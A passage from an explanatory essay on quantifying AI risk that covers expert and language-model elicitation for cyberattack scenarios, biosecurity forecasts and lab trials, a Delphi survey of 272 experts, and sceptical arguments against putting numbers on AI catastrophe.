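Drawing every value from the same expert preserves the relationship between that person's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 50 attackers with a 2% chance of success per attempt, and another expects 150 attackers with a 10% chance. If each attacker makes 10 attempts and each success causes a $200,000 loss, the first expert expects a total loss of $2 million and the second $30 million, for an average of $16 million. Averaging the factors before multiplying gives only $12 million, because it ignores that the same expert is more pessimistic about both.

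The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, but leaves out random variation from year to year. If 10% of the draws are above $1 billion, the experts think there is a 10% chance that the average is above $1 billion. The chance of losing more than $1 billion next year could be higher or lower. Murray and colleagues want to give the probability that a year's damage will exceed some amount, but this version of the method doesn't quite do that. They accept that it probably underestimates risks with a small chance of an enormous loss, and recommend modelling those separately.

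### Language models as experts

The nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They instructed the model to work through what a benchmark task involved, what else an AI that could solve it could probably do, and how much that would help an attacker. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

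On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the study, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, by a factor that could exceed ten.

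The close agreement on probabilities may also be less impressive than it sounds, because both groups saw the same baseline and a step that already succeeds 70% of the time cannot improve by much.

Both groups made some odd judgements. The simulated experts sometimes thought that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which they had apparently ignored, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The human experts became less certain as they considered more advanced AI, which seems right, but the simulated experts did not.

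### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025. According to the simulated experts, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Largest rise |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using bought passwords | Rise |
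| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Knocking websites offline | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware, small company | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware, large company | Fall |
| Highly capable state body | Sabotage of a regional power company | Rise |
| Highly capable state body | Sabotage of a large power company | Rise |
| Leading state's top cyber unit | Spying on an arms manufacturer | Fall |

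Phishing rose most because AI could already research victims and write them personal emails. The researchers estimated that the risk would be significantly higher again with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so these higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

Giving attackers AI could reduce the risk, possibly because AI hinders people who are already very good at their work, for example by misleading them. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a 10% fall in each would reduce the total by 34%.

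The other explanation is a flaw in the estimates. The baseline often had a wide, lopsided range, and the simulated experts sometimes replaced it with a narrower, more even one. For the harm with a range of $50,000 to $590,000 and a best guess of $140,000, narrowing the range to $100,000 to $200,000 reduces the mean from $200,000 to about $143,000 without changing the best guess. Murray and colleagues think both explanations apply but do not separate their effects. The same flaw may have hidden part of the rise in other scenarios, where some individual factors also fell.

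For ransomware against small companies, the study gives the whole distribution from the simulated experts:

| Yearly loss | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $9 million | $30 million |
| Most likely | $103 million | $196 million |
| 95th percentile | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is not comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose mean is higher. Between the two levels of AI, the most likely chance of success rises from 1.6% to 4.4% and the most likely number of gangs from 12 to 18.

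The range for the AI of October 2025 spans a factor of about 200. That uncertainty existed before anyone estimated it, and a label such as "high" would have hidden it. A critic could still call so wide a range useless, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Murray and colleagues put more trust in comparisons. None of the four factors was the main cause of the rise in every scenario, and the number of attempts was not the main cause in any. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who struck more often would risk attracting the police and run short of infrastructure. AI tended to help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

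The researchers also looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The evidence for power companies was mixed, because the number of attackers rose more for large companies but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

All these estimates assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, once safeguards are good enough for this to matter. In the invented example, safeguards that kept the AI from three quarters of attackers would reduce the uplift from $31.6 million to roughly $7.9 million. A company could compare that reduction with the cost of the safeguards, which it could not do with a capability threshold alone.

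### Orders of magnitude and the cost of an attack

Wisakanto and colleagues think there is too little evidence to support precise probabilities for events that have never happened, so they use bands that each cover an order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood of a harmful scenario as the product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 0.1%, the result is 1 in 20,000. An assessor using the bands would report only that the likelihood is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, then combine it with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to find one of ten risk levels.

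These bands avoid the worst fault of the matrix that Novelli and colleagues proposed, which puts every likelihood below 20% in the same column. But they are too coarse for some purposes. An assessor who recorded only the order of magnitude of the yearly loss would miss a rise from $10 million to $41.6 million, because both figures fall between $10 million and $100 million.

The greater strength of this approach is its coverage. Assessors begin with everything about an AI system that could contribute to harm, including its abilities, knowledge and tools, and the parts of society it can affect. They imagine each factor at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, then look for dangerous pairs. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence, since an AI may be excellent at planning but bad at noticing side effects. Finally, they trace paths forwards from the AI to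 possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes. This should catch risks that a list of past attacks would miss, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

An alternative is to measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) selected a set of typical attacks after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They asked experts how the resources used in past attacks were divided between stages, and looked for bottlenecks, which Murray and colleagues describe as stages that take at least 10% of the attacker's resources.

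Suppose an attack costs $100,000. The attackers spend $5,000 on researching the victim, $60,000 on finding and exploiting a flaw, $30,000 on spreading through the network and $5,000 on extortion. An AI that did all the research for free would save only 5%, while one that halved the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw would save 30%. With the second AI, a gang with a budget of $1 million could afford 14 attacks instead of 10.

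Costs are close to what tests can measure, such as hours of work saved. Defenders can also use them to decide which stages of an attack to make more expensive. But analysts can't tell from a lower cost alone how many more attacks to expect, because attackers might keep the savings or worry about the police. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easier to combine and apply to more kinds of risk, whereas an analyst has to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit to compare costs. They see the two approaches as complementary, and take costs into account when they estimate the number of attempts.

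### Biological weapons

Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They make no such claim for bias or job losses, which are harder to describe as a sequence of steps.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers how to apply the method to biology. Experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, but nothing similar exists for biological attacks, so experts must reason mostly about events that have never happened. The paper therefore recommends bringing in people who understand biological weapons, people who work on defences against them, and experts who can interpret an AI's test scores. It also puts more weight on training the experts to estimate probabilities and on recording how they disagree.

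Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline. For example, twenty years without a certain kind of attack would make a yearly chance above about 15% hard to believe. But it would not show whether the chance was 1% or 0.01%, a difference that would change the expected number of deaths by a factor of 100.

Trials with people can help fill in the individual steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of the AI model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The developers concluded that neither model materially helped novices. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few participants and one large outlier, since a trial this small could easily miss a real effect.

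The trial's question is still useful, because SaferAI's baseline is a world where attackers get no real help from AI, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model would add to the AI people already have. If existing models had already raised the yearly loss in the invented example from $10 million to $38 million, a new model that raised it to $41.6 million would be responsible for only the last $3.6 million.

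## The case for asking experts about the whole risk

A risk model covers only what its builders put into it. In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, defenders never improve their methods and higher profits never attract more criminals. A security expert who estimates next year's ransomware losses directly can allow for both, and for complications nobody thought to list. Some people therefore think the best way to estimate the size of a risk is to ask well-informed people how likely the final harm is, without estimating each step that leads to it.

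Asking experts about the whole risk also works for harms that are hard to describe as a sequence of steps. SaferAI does not claim it can model job losses, but an economist can still estimate the chance that unemployment will pass some level. This method is quicker too, because a survey can cover dozens of risks, while SaferAI's human experts got through only one kind of ransomware attack.

Researchers can ask people directly in a structured way, rather than collecting offhand guesses. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about catastrophes that could end civilisation or humanity. They found no method that was best for every purpose, but thought researchers should make more use of structured ones such as the Delphi method, which SaferAI's procedure is based on. They also complained that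 people in the field keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi survey of this kind for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The researchers recruited them by emailing people from a database, asking participants to suggest colleagues, using their professional networks and letting people nominate themselves through a public form. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey.

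Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
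| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The full scale covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

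The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as before and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description vague because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored people's answers. As a result, two experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

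These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

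Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With mitigations, five still did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The top five have almost the same average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, so their order means very little. The chance of catastrophe distinguishes them much better, because average severity, like expected annual loss, doesn't show the extremes.

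Mitigations help much more with competition than with power centralisation. One participant said this was because the companies developing AI are often also best placed to profit from it, and this advantage reinforces itself. But the researchers warn against reading too much into such comparisons, since a large fall may mean that a risk is easy to reduce or just that it started higher.

### What "catastrophic" meant

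On this scale, a financial loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, is enough to count as a catastrophe. Someone who reads that dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 will probably picture a million deaths.

These two thresholds are far apart. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to $8.3 trillion, 83 times the financial threshold. An expert who saw a 20% chance of a very expensive cyberattack and a 1% chance of a million deaths would have reported a probability of at least 20%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

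The thresholds were also partly arbitrary. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some existing harms cost more than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is worse than "severe" but not bad enough to count as "catastrophic".

Saeri and colleagues describe the results as averages of what the experts believe, which may differ from how often such events would happen. They use 10% as a convenient reference point and say that a small change in the scale could move a risk above or below it. They also caution that the low rating for AI welfare does not mean the experts thought it unimportant, because the scale did not cover harm to an AI.

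The figures also don't show the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks in the study all tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one. The researchers did not ask about this and think the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap by definition, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon counts as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

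### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A narrower question leaves less room for interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimates appeared in its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

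The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The institute also asked for the probability if AI reached various capabilities. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Conditional questions can also be used to estimate how much safeguards would reduce a risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models proprietary and resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI. Supporters of risk models count such comparisons among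 the models' main advantages, but this one didn't require a model.

The experts did much worse on timing. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The estimates show that the experts thought this unlikely. If the risk is 0.3% overall but 1.5% with the capability, the chance of the capability arriving by early 2026, the date assumed in the question, was at most 1 in 5, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. (This treats the medians as one person's answers, which they may not be.) Once the capability had arrived, an expert who stood by the conditional estimate should have raised the overall one to about 1.5%.

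In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was still 0.3%. This was a different panel, and some of its members may not have known about the test result or may have doubted that it mattered much outside a test. People may also give a capability more weight when a survey asks them to imagine it than when they hear about it in the news.

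This second survey was mainly meant to test whether forecasters could predict the results of a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had mid-2025 AI models, in some cases without their biological safeguards.

| Novices who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
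|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, finds that people with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. Newer models may help more.

Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who returned lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It seems reasonable that one trial changed their estimates so little, since the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often laboratories have accidents.

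At first, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. SaferAI's range for ransomware losses, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also spans a factor of about 200. Asking about the whole risk evidently does not remove the uncertainty, although the forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial results and each other's answers.

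### The whole or the parts?

In the comments under a SaferAI post about its cyberattack models, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned whether all the steps were worth the trouble. Roger suggested telling cybersecurity experts everything a new AI model can do and asking them how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI defended the steps.

Roger's first argument was about how people react. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will run out. Governments may step in. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they may be slow to fix them. Any of these could change the total a lot, and Roger thought it better to estimate them roughly than to leave them out for a tidier process.

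The second argument was that narrow questions can hide disagreement. Suppose two experts accept every figure in the invented ransomware example, in which AI raises the yearly loss from $10 million to $41.6 million. One expects the extra profits to double the number of attackers, while the other expects companies to tighten their security until only half as many attacks succeed. Their own totals would be $83.2 million and $20.8 million, but they seem to agree on $41.6 million because the organisers chose a model that neither of them believes.

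Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about. Experts who disagree about a total may also be imagining different things, for example if one is thinking of small shops and the other of hospitals. Narrow questions keep everyone on the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. And a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to decide what to fix.

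Kryś conceded that the fixed number of attacks is probably one of the models' biggest weaknesses, and that it isn't clear whether better answers to narrow questions produce a better total when combined. Modelling the links between factors would mean asking experts for still more numbers, which they might estimate badly. Kryś also had no good counterargument to the idea that different interpretations could be useful, since averaging over them might cover more of the possibilities. SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to check its models, but has lacked the time and money.

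Roger also wants experts to explain their reasoning and would welcome better data on the narrow questions, so the two positions are closer than they first look. They differ on whether a formula or a person should produce the final figure. Roger's second argument seems strong here, because experts' agreement about the parts is poor evidence for a total if nobody has asked them whether they accept how the model combines those parts. But the argument supports asking about the total in addition to the parts, and a company that had only the total would not know which defence to improve.

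### Comparing the two approaches

Kryś cited a textbook that supports breaking questions down with studies from 1988 to 1996, but accepted that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) provides more recent evidence on forecasts of what another person will decide to do, which is much the same problem as predicting whether criminals will attack.

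In April 2019, researchers asked 96 people how likely it was that the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election within 30 days. They then asked for the lowest chance of success at which she would call one, and for her actual chance of success. Other questions concerned a possible cannabis drink from Coca-Cola and the tennis player Rafael Nadal's plans. Participants earned more for better forecasts.

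If people act when their chance of success, *s*, is above the minimum they would accept, *m*, then:

P(act) = P(s > m)

A forecaster might guess that May had a 70% chance of success and would call an election if that chance were at least 60%. If the forecaster were certain of both figures, May would definitely call the election. If the 10-point gap is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the probability that she calls it is 69%. That probability approaches 50% as the uncertainty grows.

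In about 30% of cases, a participant's direct forecast was on the opposite side of 50% from what their other answers implied. For example, someone might have thought May's chances were better than she needed and still put the probability of an election below 50%. Almost two thirds of the participants did this at least once. They gave the direct forecast again at the end, but only 30% changed it, and those changes removed few of the inconsistencies.

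An inconsistency shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. It still weakens Roger's first argument. Although people who answer a direct question can take an opponent's incentives into account, their answers in this experiment often didn't fit their own view of those incentives. The method also shows that a model can include an attacker's decision if its builders ask about it.

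Righetti tried both approaches on one AI risk, an epidemic started deliberately by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model multiplies factors such as the number of people able to make a virus, the share who would try, and the chance that an attack would spread. Six experts and five superforecasters each estimated every factor, saw the total their estimates implied, and then gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from it.

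Several experts gave totals that differed from the model's, but Righetti judged that overall it approximated their beliefs well. In their median answers, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for the number of deaths. The experts were therefore far less sure of the total than of the first step towards it, which fits Roger's suspicion that most of the difficulty lies in getting from the parts to the whole.

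This was a weak test of the model because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and saw the calculated total just before giving their own. A stronger test would be to randomly assign experts to estimate either the total or its components for a figure that will soon be known, such as next year's ransom payments, and see which group came closer.

### Who is on the panel

A survey's result also depends on who answers it. Suppose there are 1,000 experts on some risk. 200 are worried and put the risk at 30%, while 800 are relaxed and put it at 2%. The average across all 1,000 is 7.6%. If half of the worried experts reply to a survey but only one in eight of the relaxed experts do, each group sends 100 replies and the average is 16%. The response rate in this example is 20%, the same as for the invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track.

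The researchers think experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, though nothing in the study shows that this happened. Having experts rate only their own field could add to this bias, since people may choose to study a risk because it worries them. When all 272 experts could name their three biggest concerns from the whole list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th, compared with 20th when the experts on it rated its severity.

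Asking superforecasters instead of specialists can also change the estimate. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risks than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 0.85%. In the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to succeed, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. Both estimates were too high, the virologists' by much more, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But one trial can't show which group is better at estimating the chance of an epidemic, and in the institute's first study the two groups largely agreed.

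Surveying language models costs less than surveying experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from much of the same text. More expensive models also tended to give higher estimates, so even here the result depends on which models are surveyed.

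### Which average

The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a newspaper could truthfully report either "AI researchers see a 5% risk" or a figure three times as high. The gap can be wider still. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some disaster:

0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 8.4%, 40%

The median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 1.9%.

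The advantage of the mean is that it takes every answer fully into account. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of the disaster is 10%, and most of that comes from the expert who said 40%. But the mean is very sensitive to that one answer. If it had been 90%, the mean would have doubled to 20%, while the median would have stayed at 1%. The median is therefore safer when an extreme answer may come from someone who misread the question, but worse when it comes from the only person who has noticed the danger.

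The Delphi study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians. This is one reason not to compare the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities with the 0.3% for an epidemic. The two estimates also cover different harms and periods, and come from different panels. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone who prefers medians can calculate them.

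## The case against putting numbers on AI risk

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of a percent to more than 20%. Because of this wide range, some people conclude that governments should stop relying on the estimates. Not all of these sceptics think the risks are small, and many want more spending on defences, but they don't think that spending should depend on anyone's estimate.

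### No reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify a figure to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past crashes by similar drivers (a reference class). A card player can work out the odds from the rules. Asteroid researchers do some of both. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests.

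There is no good reference class for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters with specialists, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

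A good record on other questions would not show which forecasters to trust on AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times too likely, yet on a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show who was better. The figure is so high partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events below 1%, but it would still take roughly 100,000 questions. Skill at forecasting rare floods also may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

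Guesses about AI risk start to sound like measurements when they are expressed as numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess does not provide one.

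This is a strong objection to figures for extinction. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends it to AI risk in general, which seems to go too far. Ransomware has a baseline, though a poor one, and many forecasters changed their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic after one laboratory trial reported its results.

Even for extinction, someone who refuses to give a number still has to judge how likely it is. The 2024 essay, for example, claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader asked in the comments how anyone could know that if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so it is not obvious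 who should bear that burden.

Beard and colleagues make the more practical reply that anyone choosing which of two catastrophic risks to reduce needs some idea of their sizes. They also think a subjective probability should come with reasons that other people can challenge. Many published figures come without such reasons, though the tournament did publish its forecasters' reasoning in detail.

### When the tail decides the average

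The economist Martin Weitzman raised a different problem in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they cannot rule out very large warming, and its probability falls only slowly as the warming gets more extreme. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no upper limit. An analyst can impose a limit, but the estimate then depends mostly on the limit chosen.

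The same thing can happen with any heavy-tailed loss. Suppose a certain kind of AI-enabled cyberattack has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, but nobody knows how much rarer bigger losses are. Each tenfold increase in the loss might be 20 times less likely, or only five times less likely.

| Loss | Chance (20 times rarer) | Chance × loss | Chance (5 times rarer) | Chance × loss |
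|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $50 million | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.025% | $25 million | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.00125% | $12.5 million | 0.08% | $800 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.00006% | $6 million | 0.016% | $1.6 billion |
| Total | | $194 million | | $3.1 billion |

The totals differ by a factor of 16, but experience would barely help anyone choose between them, because twenty years without a loss of $10 billion or more would be 90% likely in the first version and 60% likely in the second. More than half of the second version's total comes from the last row, and adding a row for $100 trillion would double that total.

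Researchers estimate the tail from smaller events, but they have to assume its shape. Beard and colleagues cite one study that assumes deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, which gives a heavy tail, and another that assumes deaths from flu pandemics follow an exponential curve, which gives a much thinner one.

The problem gets worse if there is no agreed limit on the size of the loss. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have been born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction is counted this way, almost any probability above zero would make AI everyone's top priority.

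William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied to Weitzman that the infinite result needs special assumptions, in particular that people would be willing to give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. They plainly do not behave that way about asteroids. One can also accept Weitzman's point as an argument against averages and still use the probabilities. In the second version, the yearly chance of losing at least $100 billion is 0.496%, and adding the row that doubles the average raises this only to 0.499%. A regulator that limits the chance of a large accident, as HSE does for industrial sites, therefore doesn't need to know how far the tail extends. It still needs to know which version is right, and the sceptics have a point about that.

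### Harms with no common unit

Some harms perhaps should not be weighed against benefits. Suppose a welfare office buys software that pays a million people one day sooner but wrongly accuses 100 of them of fraud. If an analyst values the day at €1 per person and a false accusation at €5,000, the software produces €1 million of benefit and €500,000 of harm. With two million claimants, the same values would justify up to 400 false accusations. But having more claimants does not make a false accusation any less wrong for the person accused. Rights are supposed to protect individuals from this sort of calculation, and putting a price on a violation can make it look like an ordinary cost.

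The EU's AI Act gives this objection some force because it applies the idea of risk to fundamental rights. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes a tension between the two, because "risk" implies a quantity while lawyers usually treat rights qualitatively.

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, sees the Act as a compromise between rights and innovation. Such compromises are common with new technologies. Early in the Industrial Revolution, the law tolerated considerable damage from steam engines and defective products, and liability became stricter later, when safety was cheaper. Mantelero thinks the Act relies too much on managing risk and too little on clear principles for AI, and could end up as only a safety and security law. He wants assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights to be central, with both experts and the people affected taking part.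 He also objects to leaving this to technical standards bodies, because they lack the right expertise.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticised the way courts balance rights. He argued that if judges treat a right as one value among others, it loses its strict priority, and a large enough public benefit can always outweigh it.

Defenders of balancing can reply that European courts do it routinely. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate. In 2014, the Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store everyone's call records, because it interfered with privacy more than fighting serious crime strictly required. The weight formula that Novelli and colleagues adapted for the AI Act is an attempt to write this kind of reasoning down.

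But the Court didn't calculate a price for privacy, and the Charter says that any limit must respect the "essence" of a right. The practice of courts is therefore good evidence that rights can sometimes be compared, but it gives little support for adding them up in euros.

The objection also leaves many uses for numbers. If a second program catches just as much fraud but falsely accuses only 20 people, the office has no good reason to use the first. Comparing the programs this way requires counting the false accusations, but not putting a value on each one. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk allows this, since the consequence of a scenario can be a list rather than a single number.

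### Who chooses the model

A modeler makes many small choices, which together can decide the result. In the invented ransomware example, AI raised the expected annual loss from $10 million to $41.6 million. An AI company could argue that each of the four factors behind the higher figure should be 30% lower. Each change might be defensible, given how poor the data are. But together they multiply the loss by 0.24 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which brings it back to about $10 million and removes the estimated effect of AI.

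Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking", but there can also be pressure toward high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research attracts people inclined to high estimates, and that giving a high figure has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. Some scoring rules add to this pressure because they give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to a rare event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to estimate high.

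Verbal risk ratings are no harder to manipulate than numbers, however. An AI company can change "low" to "very low" without changing any calculation that an outsider could check, and under the AI Act a provider can exempt its own system by writing down why it qualifies. With a model, a reviewer can at least trace the source of the 30% change, but might still underrate it, as happened in SaferAI's test of its review process. A regulator could reduce the danger of manipulation by having someone other than the seller choose the inputs, or by asking for results from several models. Either option costs money, and few regulators have the staff.

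### Policies that do not depend on the odds

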